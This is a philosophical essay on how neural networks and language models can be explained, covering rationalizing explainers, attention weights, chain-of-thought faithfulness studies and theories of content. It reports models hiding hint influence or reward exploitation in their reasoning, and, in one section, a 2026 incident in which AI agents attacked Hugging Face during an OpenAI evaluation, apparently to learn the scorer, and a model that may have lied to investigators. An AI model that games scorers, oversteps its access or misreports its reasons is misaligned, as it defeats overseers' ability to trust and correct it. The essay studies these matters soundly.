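Sometimes we know a system's reason but not how to interpret it. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system counted asthma as a good sign might have sent those patients home. Engineers who want to repair or improve a network also need to know how it works, whatever reasons they attribute to it.

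### A good reason and the reason it was done

A decision can be justifiable even if nobody made it for the reason that justifies it. The applicant with five missed payments and one year of steady income might be a bad risk by any sensible lender's standards. If the star-sign unit caused the network to refuse her, there was still good reason to refuse her, but the network did not refuse her for that reason.

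Which of these claims matters depends on who is asking. An applicant who wants to know whether she should have got the loan may care mainly about her record. A regulator also has to think about the next applicant, whom the star-sign unit may refuse for no good reason. The regulator therefore needs the explanation to be true of the network, not just reasonable.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built a system that supplies reasonable explanations without trying to make them true of the machine. It comments on a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, collecting 225 moves paired with the players' comments. They used these to write a grammar that could produce similar comments for any move, then trained a network on the grammar's sentences.

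The explaining network receives the position before the move, the move, and the position after it, but no information about how the program chose the move. The later version described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) also receives the number of lives left, which is still a fact about the game. So the system would have no basis for explaining the same move differently if one program had planned it carefully and another had chosen it at random.

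On three maps, the network's sentences matched the right rule of the grammar between 69% and 80% of the time, while always choosing the most common rule was right at most 20% of the time. These figures measure how well the network had learned when a human player would say something, not whether its comments were true of the program.

Fifty-three people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically but described themselves differently. One gave the human-style reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot that gave human-style reasons as the most satisfying, and the most common justification they gave was that it explained itself. One participant said that its comments made it possible to "get into" its mind.

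Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always know why they acted and may invent a plausible reason when asked. They note that we accept such reasons as giving some insight into other people, and they recommend adding other kinds of explanation where accuracy matters.

Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that these comments are not explanations. They describe how the program could have come to make its move, but we want to know how it actually did. Scientists also use fictions, such as frictionless planes, but those help us understand something true, whereas these comments hide the truth behind plausible sentences. Grimsley also objects that the network producing the comments is a black box too, which leaves two things to explain instead of one.

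The complaint about the second black box seems weak. A doctor's account of a patient's illness may be correct even though nobody can read the doctor's brain. Grimsley's better point is that an explanation must be sensitive to what really happened. That point applies here because the program's way of choosing could change completely without changing the comment. Some of the comments may still be true. A program that has learned to cross the road safely may well wait because a car is coming, as a person would. But the comment would then be true because players and programs face the same traffic, and the system gives us no way to tell when their reasons differ.

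In Grimsley's other example, researchers withdrew an explanation after running experiments. Some networks have an *attention* mechanism, which gives each part of the input a weight. If a network rates a film review as negative and gives a high weight to the word "waste", it is natural to say that the word caused the rating. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that changing the weights to favour an unimportant word like "was" could leave the rating the same. Serrano and Smith removed many of the highest weights and also got the same output. Both pairs concluded that attention weights do not explain what a network does. They gave up an explanation that had seemed sensible because what it cited appeared to make no difference.

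### The reasons that language models give

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a *chain of thought*, a passage of working, before it answers. The chain of thought looks like a record of the model's reasons, so researchers have tested whether it mentions things they know influenced the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran such a test on 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. The five hints that consisted of added text were influential in 10,276 runs, about a third of the time. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged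 the hint.

It did so in 69.7% of these runs overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model made little difference. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and referred the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed most about the professor:

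| What the hint appealed to | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| an answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| what the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

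A likely reason is that the word search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. A model might mention the professor and then say it worked out the answer itself. How often models state their real reasons therefore depends on what we count as stating a reason.

The design comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, against 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, perhaps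 because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, or the model had changed. In all three studies, models often left out something that changed their answer, but we can't judge how far to trust a model's explanations from any single percentage.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of answers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information, though some answers may omit it simply because they are short.

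These tests show that stated reasons are often incomplete, but not that they are false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might make a model look harder at option C and find an argument for it, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. Both the hint and the argument would be causes of the answer. A model that is unsure may also change its answer merely because the prompt is different, and some of these changes will be to the hinted option by chance.

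To find out whether the stated reasons have any effect, researchers have to change them. Young describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied a good deal between tasks. Where the answer stays the same whatever the chain of thought contains, we should treat the chain of thought much like the comments on *Frogger*.

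All these researchers assume that a stated reason is faithful only if it is somehow related to what produced the answer. None of them tests whether a state has its effect because of its content, since adding a hint to a prompt changes the activations as well as their content.

### A motive for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would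 mark the agents' work, rather than by stealing the answers.

They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. For 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, they asked other AI agents to list every motive expressed in the chain of thought. These reviewers listed an interest in the scorer for 97 of the 100, and an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' work for 89. When asked for each agent's *main* motive, the reviewers chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The agents' beliefs give this ranking some support. Many were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to try to steal solutions.

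Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and that tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worried that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was, and they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Zerilli could assume good faith because he was writing about networks that only make predictions, which he thought too simple to deceive anyone, but that assumption is not safe for systems like these.

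In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) describes these motives as the reasons that the agents gave in their chains of thought. Young's results suggest that this evidence might mislead, because the hints that his models acknowledged least often were appeals to an expert or to their own past answers, which he describes as social pressure. If the agents were similar, their chains of thought may understate how much they were influenced by others having joined. The analysis listed helping other agents as a motive for only 21 of the 100, and an assignment from another agent for 25. But Young studied different models in a very different setting, so his results are only a reason for doubt.

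Giving some agents the scorer's code would test the motive more directly. If agents joined to learn about the scorer, those who already had its code should be less likely to join. If they were after solutions, having the code should matter less. The investigators could not run this experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. If someone ran the experiment and the code made no difference, the investigators would have good reason to withdraw their explanation.

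Even if the agents did have this motive, we would still need to explain why. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another. The investigation looked for what Dretske would call the triggering causes of the attack. It did not cover the structuring causes, such as how training produced the agents' behaviour.

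### What acceptance and withdrawal can settle

People need different explanations for different purposes. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, discusses the view that we should aim for intentional explanations where AI replaces human decision-makers, and argues that knowing the inner workings often helps where we want a scientific explanation. She thinks neither kind is right for every case. An applicant deciding whether to appeal needs to know what counted against her, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know where it is. The investigators at OpenAI needed a motive partly because it could cover hundreds of agents that did different things. A list of activations would not have covered them all in six days.

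We know less about when people abandon explanations. Researchers do so when an experiment shows that what the explanation cites made no difference, as with attention weights. We don't know whether the 53 people who liked the *Frogger* comments would have done the same, because Ehsan and colleagues left for later work how inaccurate the comments could become before people lost confidence in them. The comments' high ranking shows that an explanation can satisfy people without being sensitive to the machine's reasons, so satisfaction is poor evidence that content explains anything.

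Withdrawal is better evidence, but every position on content can account for it. When the auditor finds that star signs decided the loan, someone who thinks content must be efficacious will say the bank cited the wrong cause. Jackson and Pettit can say registering a high credit risk did not ensure the refusal, since h was disconnected. Egan can say the bank's gloss misdescribed what the network was computing. They would all withdraw the same explanation and accept it again if someone reconnected h.

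That the bank carries on as before after the philosopher's discovery doesn't show that content can explain without being efficacious, because the bank may never have thought about the question or may not believe the philosopher. To find out what people expect of an explanation, we could describe the twin networks to many people and ask whether "it registered a high credit risk" still explains the refusal. If most of them said that it does, a philosopher who requires explanations to cite efficacious properties would be using the word "explain" more strictly than they do. Their answers would not, however, be evidence about what the content of h causes.

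## Whether a complete causal account of a network leaves something unexplained

Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant everything it has on her case: the formula for h, the threshold, her two numbers, and a record of every operation on the chip. Whether she has anything left to ask depends partly on what counts as a complete explanation.

In one sense, an explanation is complete if it cites a sufficient cause. Given the threshold, an activation of 4 guarantees an output of 1, so "h was 4" is enough, even for someone who doesn't know what produced the 4. A more demanding standard requires an explanation to describe every step of the mechanism from the inputs to the output. The most demanding standard requires it to answer every legitimate why-question about the case. A description of the network's arithmetic in a single case doesn't explain why an output of 1 is a refusal, why missed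 payments count against people at all, or why the network is usually right.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes its version of the whole-mechanism standard from the philosopher Carl Craver, who wanted causal models to include every relevant part and operation, with no gaps or placeholders. An account of the loan network that mentions only weights and activations fails this test because it leaves out the chip. The paper calls such accounts "mechanism sketches" and says they are good enough for most research, since people who want to check or improve a network rarely need to know the voltages. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), by contrast, criticises gaps in the mechanisms that interpretability researchers have proposed. Drawing on research on brains, it warns that finding the circuits necessary and sufficient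 for a behaviour may not be enough to explain it.

At the level of computation, there is always at least one complete explanation of what a network does on a given input, which is a list of every number it computed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and considers it valid and complete but not necessarily good, because researchers want explanations for different purposes. Millière and Buckner go further and think that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context.

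A complete causal account may seem to leave something unexplained only because nobody can take in billions of multiplications. The loan network can be used to check this, because its full record fits on one line. If that line still leaves a question about the refusal unanswered, the length of the account isn't the reason.

### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

Kim's *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989) asks whether we can explain one piece of behaviour in two ways. If somebody climbs a ladder, we could explain this by her goals and beliefs, perhaps that she wants her hat and thinks it is on the roof, or by the processes in her nerves and muscles. Norman Malcolm had argued in 1968 that the physiological explanation rules out the one by goals and beliefs. In the abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), Kim answers that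 both explanations can stand, with a qualification.

The qualification comes from his principle of explanatory exclusion, that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Two explanations of the climb can therefore both be correct if at least one is incomplete, as when one person blames a fire on a match and another on the dry straw. They can also both be correct if one depends on the other, which is how Kim treats human action in a passage quoted in the blog post *quote of day* (2011). Someone's reasons may help to make a muscle contract, but their power to do so depends on that of the accompanying neural event.

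*Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* reports that Kim knew much depended on the words "complete" and "independent" but declined to define them. We can apply the three senses of completeness to the loan network. If a complete explanation is one that cites a sufficient cause, "h was 4" is complete and "it registered a high credit risk" is not, because the engineer's replacement unit registered a high risk with an activation of 0 and the applicant got the loan. Adding the bank's code would make the second explanation sufficient, but it would then depend on the activation. If completeness requires the whole mechanism, the credit-risk explanation is far from complete. If it requires an answer to every why-question, neither explanation is complete. In each case, we can keep both explanations without violating Kim's principle. It excludes only the claim, which hardly anyone holds, that content fully explains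 the output without the arithmetic.

A follower of Kim might reply that a dependent explanation is not worth having. The philosopher Lee McIntyre reads Kim as holding that where one thing depends on another as mental properties depend on physical ones, the only genuine explanation is the reductive one. This seems to follow if we count explanations by the causes they refer to. According to *Explanatory exclusion and extensional individuation* (2009), Kim argued that a mental explanation and a neurological one are not really distinct, because they refer to the same causal relation between events. His critics object that too many descriptions would then give the same explanation. Suppose an auditor underlines the 4. "The number that the auditor later underlined made the output 1" refers to the same cause as "h was 4", but it would not help anyone understand the output. Gibb, in *Explanatory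 Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, concludes that Kim's principle is only as plausible as his way of counting explanations, and finds both available defences of it implausible.

Fuhrmann and Mendonça, in *Causas excludentes*, defend Kim's principle, deriving it from causal exclusion and the assumption that explanations state facts. But they also hold that when we explain something physical by something mental, the mental property is relevant to the explanation without being causally relevant. This leaves room for content even if Kim's principle is true, although on their view we still need an account of the grounding relation between mental and physical properties.

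### Two explanations of two facts

Kim's principle applies to explanations of the same event, so another reply is that the two explanations explain different things. In the ladder example, physiology might explain why her legs moved, and her reasons might explain why she climbed. Neil Campbell holds a version of this view on which reasons explain actions without being causal explanations, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, this removes the competition between the two. *Mental causation and the paradoxes of explanation* (2005) argues that philosophers who answer Kim by pointing to our success in explaining things by reasons also need this reply. However, Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find none of the standard versions of this reply entirely successful.

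How well separating two facts works for networks depends on which facts we separate. Separating the fact that the output is 1 from the fact that it is a refusal doesn't help much. The arithmetic explains why the output is 1, and under the bank's rules a 1 is a refusal, so Kim could say that one slightly longer explanation covers both.

Unlike a single decision, the network's success rate is not an event. Complete causal records of a thousand decisions would not explain it, because they don't include which borrowers went on to default. If we added the borrowers' histories, we would probably find that a shortage of money often caused both the missed payments and the later default. We would then be much closer to understanding why the network is usually right, and everything we had added would be causal. But our account would now cover the borrowers and whatever connects them to the network,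 as well as the network itself.

A causal account that covers only the network can be complete by the whole-mechanism standard and still fail to answer questions that a wider causal account would answer.

### The grammar module

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT and similar systems really understand questions and have beliefs. They reject the argument that a language model is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text and this fully explains everything the model does. They ask whether "everything the model does" includes understanding questions. If it does, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if not, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

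A sceptic could avoid begging the question by setting out to explain only which words the model produces, and then asking what evidence of understanding remains. But explaining those words would not show that the model is "just" a causal mechanism, in the same way that explaining every fold and tear in a banknote by its linen and cotton would not show that the note is worthless.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that researchers who look for mechanisms inside a network can miss reasoning that is there. Claude can work out how many results are possible in a four-person race if exactly two runners tie. There are 6 pairs who might tie, and 6 orders in which the pair and the other two runners can finish, so the answer is 36. Suppose Claude just says "36", and researchers find only linear algebra inside it. Cappelen and Dever think the researchers would be wrong to conclude that Claude didn't reason.

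Cappelen and Dever compare it to an imaginary speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. The module is too slow to use in conversation, so she normally puts sentences together by rough shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping a few words. At quiet moments her brain sends some of these sentences to the module and adjusts the shortcuts if a sentence breaks the rules. Cappelen and Dever hold that she follows the rules of grammar when she speaks, even though the module isn't running. Someone who examined her brain in mid-sentence would find the shortcuts but miss the rules. They add that a linguist who corrected her, or a community whose habits had shaped hers, would do as well as a module in her head.

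But the module is missing only because the examination was so brief. The module corrected the shortcuts, and correction is a causal process. A researcher who watched the speaker's brain for a year would see the module reject sentences and the shortcuts change. If the linguist did the correcting, the researcher would have to watch the linguist too, which would only make the mechanism larger. Training is likewise part of a network's causal history, as one of its structuring causes, so a mechanistic account can include it.

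Cappelen and Dever could answer that this history explains how the shortcuts came to agree with the rules, but not why a sentence is *wrong* when the shortcuts produce it and the rules forbid it. Suppose, similarly, that the bank has a slow formula that uses twenty facts about each applicant, and has trained the loan network to agree with that formula as often as possible. The network then refuses someone whom the formula would have accepted. Its arithmetic was correct, and the record of the run shows no sign of a mistake. The refusal is a mistake because the formula sets the standard. The formula plausibly does so because the bank trained the network against it and would retrain the network if there were many such cases. These are all causal facts, although they determine non-causally that the refusal was a mistake. The wider causal account therefore includes everything that makes the refusal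 a mistake, even if the word "mistake" doesn't appear in it.

Following the rules probably does not explain what the speaker says either. Someone who had the same shortcuts by luck would produce the same sentences, just as the bank that got its weight by luck made the same predictions as the other bank. The speaker's shortcuts are so reliable because something kept correcting them, and her following the rules does point to that correction.

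Calling such a process *reasoning* raises a further problem. Cappelen and Dever accept that someone who has memorised the answers to a set of questions doesn't reason when she gives them. But a careful teacher might have worked out every answer and corrected her until she had them all right. If being corrected by something that applies the rules is enough for reasoning, then she does reason. Cappelen and Dever could reply that she couldn't answer a new question, while the speaker could. But then the speaker's ability to handle new cases matters as well as the correction, and researchers could find that ability by studying the speaker's shortcuts.

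Researchers sometimes find intermediate steps inside a model. In the experiments on Claude, a state labelled "spider" came between the question about webs and the answer "8". Experiments could reveal an error in a content-level explanation that cites such a step, but it is much less clear what would count against an explanation that cites steps that don't occur in the model.

### The picture of a snout

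In Cappelen and Dever's other example, researchers take a unit in a network that identifies animals and calculate which image would activate it most. The image looks to them like a dog's snout, so they say that the unit detects snouts and that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever reply that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and that the interpretation of it as a snout comes from the researchers. For the researchers' explanation to be right, something about the network would have to make the image a picture of a snout.

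They illustrate the danger by supposing that whenever you thought of Aristotle, a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina became active. Nobody would conclude that you were representing Argentina, or that Argentina played any part in your thinking.

The argument is convincing against anyone who relies on the picture alone, but researchers can also ask what the rest of the network does with the unit. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the causes of a state are not enough to determine its content, because too many things lie on the path from a dog to an activation, including the reflected light and the image on the retina. We also have to consider the state's function in the larger system and how later parts use it. Nothing in your brain responds to the outline of the active neurons, but later layers of the network may well respond to the unit. If lowering the unit's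 activation makes the network worse at recognising dogs whose snouts are visible, but not dogs whose snouts are hidden, the label is more than a description of a picture.

We could not learn from such an experiment whether the unit is about snouts or about photographs of snouts, so we would have to look outside the network. Cappelen and Dever agree that something there may settle the question. They suggest that an image might be about snouts because it resembles them, because its creator meant it to be, or because snouts reliably cause it. The last two are facts about causes, so if one of them fixes the content, a wide enough causal account already includes it. As Cappelen and Dever say, we would still need a philosophical argument to show that this fact fixes the content, but the gap would be in our theory of content rather than in the causal account.

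### Representations as part of the mechanism

The opposite view is that a mechanistic account already includes representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations in this field to meet four conditions. They must be *model-level*, explaining the output of the neural network itself and not of a larger product built around it, and *ontic*, referring to things that really exist. They must also be *causal-mechanistic*, following the process from start to finish without a gap, and *falsifiable*.

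Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it strange that we can know everything about a network at the lowest level, including all its numbers, and still not understand it. They think we lack a shorter account of its computation, and that a trained network's internal structure makes such an account possible.

A shorter account has to match both the steps of the process and its result. The rival model in which h holds only the number of missed payments gives the right output for every applicant but gets the inner step wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call it behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

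They describe the steps as computations over representations. They define "representation" using Harding's criteria of information, use and misrepresentation, and interpret all three causally. A representation is an effect of some feature of the input and a cause of the network's behaviour, and we can intervene on it. If this is right, the dispute about whether a causal account leaves out content rests on a mistake. "It registered a high credit risk" would describe part of the mechanism at a more useful level than a description of the multiplications would.

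This view is attractive because it explains why swapping an inner state is evidence about content, and it gives content-level explanations a clear way to be false. Williams and colleagues support part of it by pointing out that scientists find mechanisms at many levels, from ecosystems to molecules, and that no single level is the truly mechanistic one.

The weak point is the requirement that explanations be model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a representation corresponds to features of the input data "and hence the external world". But the twins may have learned from identical files of numbers, in which case the input data don't determine which part of the world a representation corresponds to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish causal-mechanistic explanations from those that cite a purpose, such as explaining the heart by its function of pumping blood. But on Dretske's and Shea's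 theories, a state has content partly because of its function, so an explanation that stayed inside the model would leave out some of what makes the state a representation of credit. A biologist can give a causal account of how the heart got its function, but only by including the animal's ancestors. Similarly, a causal account of how h got its function would have to include the training records or the bank.

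Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept limits of this kind. They note that people mostly deal with AI *systems*, which may combine a model with tools or other models, and that studying the model alone may not explain what the system does, just as studying single birds may not explain a flock. Their account is best understood as complete for one purpose, explaining how a network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

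### A record of a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to go beyond features and find a system's *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing or wanting something to be true. He imagines a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's goals and judgements as they changed. For a chess program, the list might begin with the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

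A list of active concepts would not be enough, because it would leave out how the system combines them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. The list would also leave out the system's attitude. Chalmers contrasts a system that believes that banks often deny loans to people from some group with one that has this as its goal.

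He accepts that we might predict everything a system does from its algorithm and its interaction with its surroundings, without mentioning attitudes. But he thinks such an explanation would be hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations, and would not tell us *why* the system acted as it did. He calls himself a pluralist and thinks each kind of explanation has virtues the other lacks.

"5 minus 1 is 4, which is above the threshold" does explain why the output was 1, so his complaint about *why* is presumably that it doesn't give a *reason*. To see what a reason adds, imagine two lending programs that have so far refused the same people, all from one part of the city. One wants to avoid losses and believes that people there rarely repay, while the other wants to keep them from borrowing. If we showed both programs good evidence that these people do repay, we would expect the first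 to start lending and the second to keep refusing. This difference is useful to know and would be very hard to read off billions of weights. Still, a full description of the two mechanisms would imply it, because the programs could not react differently to the evidence if they were alike inside. The attitudes in this case add a way to find and state the difference.

An explanation in terms of attitudes can also leave out something that the mechanism explains. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers changed a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if it now believed the tower was there. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The belief doesn't explain this failure, so we have to ask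 how the model stores and retrieves what it has learned.

Chalmers doesn't think attitudes are independent of causes either. He starts from David Lewis's problem of how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, given all the physical facts about him. For a neural network, Chalmers's version starts from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment. These facts are meant to determine the network's attitudes, given a complete theory of content, which nobody has. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Chalmers wants to find representations in the mechanism, but he allows for more of the surroundings that externalists consider essential.

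He also suggests that researchers who don't know the surroundings could log a description that fits whatever is there, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For the loan network, this might be "the thing these inputs measure is high". Such an entry would be true of both twins and would be enough for an engineer who wanted to predict the next output, but it would not satisfy the applicant, who asked about her credit.

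### Explanations that are not causal

A causal account might also leave something out because some explanations of networks are not causal. Grimsley (2020) argued that causal explanations of deep networks are bound to fail. He thought we probably cannot intervene on just one node in a network with so many connections, because we cannot disentangle its value from those of the other nodes.

Later practice counts against Grimsley, since researchers now routinely change single activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can do this at any point in the calculation and as precisely as they like. The connections between the nodes are no obstacle, because they produce the effect we want to measure. When we lower h from 4 to 1, the output changes *because* it is connected to h. Grimsley also argued, correctly, that people cannot take in the causal relations among so many nodes, but those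 relations exist and can be tested a few at a time.

The argument would be stronger if it were about concepts, because changing the "ant" direction may change other concepts too. This makes it harder to know which label an effect supports, but it does not show that causal explanation fails.

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that we should look for causes in networks. If a bank runs the same network on a hundred computers and one breaks down and outputs a 0, we say that the computer went wrong, not the network. Buijsman concludes that the network is an abstract object, roughly a mathematical function with instructions for computing it, so strictly speaking there are causes in each computer but none in the network. An output still depends on the input, in the sense that it would have been different if the input had been, and he thinks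 that explanations of networks describe this kind of dependence. He removes the word "cause" from each of Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a network's inputs, inner values or training data can meet them all.

Dependence of this sort may run in both directions. Some programs take a refused application and calculate the smallest change to it that would have led to an offer. So we can say that if the output had been 0, the applicant would have had fewer missed payments, as well as the reverse. Yet nobody thinks the refusal explains the missed payments. Buijsman's solution is that any computer running the network has to process the input before it reaches the output. This seems right, but it reintroduces causes, in the machines, to settle which way the explanations run.

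If he is correct, "h was 4" doesn't cite an efficacious property, so mechanistic explanations of the network would be no more causal than those that mention credit. That would be a problem for a philosopher who insists that explanations must cite efficacious properties. The two kinds of explanation would still not be equally good, because the output would have been different if h had been 1 but not if h had been about water. When we ask why the output is 1, content fails the mathematical test of dependence, just as it failed the causal one.

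Some of Buijsman's examples are better evidence that a causal account can be incomplete. One is a theorem about fairness. Suppose that a bank's network refuses a share *t* of the applicants who would default and a share *f* of those who would repay, and that these shares are the same in two groups of people. If a share *p* of a group would default, the network refuses this share of the group:

refusal rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

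Suppose that in both groups the network refuses 80% of applicants who would default (t = 0.8) and 10% of those who would not (f = 0.1). If half of one group would default and a fifth of the other, the network refuses 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. In general, the two refusal rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in p, the share of each group that would default. The rates are equal only if the groups default equally often or if t equals f, in which case the network is no more likely to refuse a defaulter than anyone else.

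By tracing every calculation in this network, we could learn why it refused more people in one group, but not that every other useful network must do the same if it treats defaulters in both groups alike and repayers in both groups alike. We need the theorem to show that, and the theorem does not describe how any network works. So a causal account leaves at least one legitimate why-question open.

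We can't answer it by appealing to content, however. The same formula would apply to a farmer with two fields, one of which needs water more often. To measure t and f, we need to know which outputs were mistakes, and that requires knowing what the outputs are about. But the theorem takes t and f as given and applies whatever they measure.

Grimsley saw this limit of mathematical explanation himself. Graph theory explains why nobody could walk across each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, and the graph's correspondence to the city is obvious. But when a network distinguishes strawberries from bananas, we can describe its calculations exactly and still want to know how they relate to the fruit. Grimsley thinks this question is not only about the mathematics. An answer would have to mention the differences between strawberries and bananas, the photographs that showed them, and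 the people who labelled the photographs, all of which helped to cause the network's weights.
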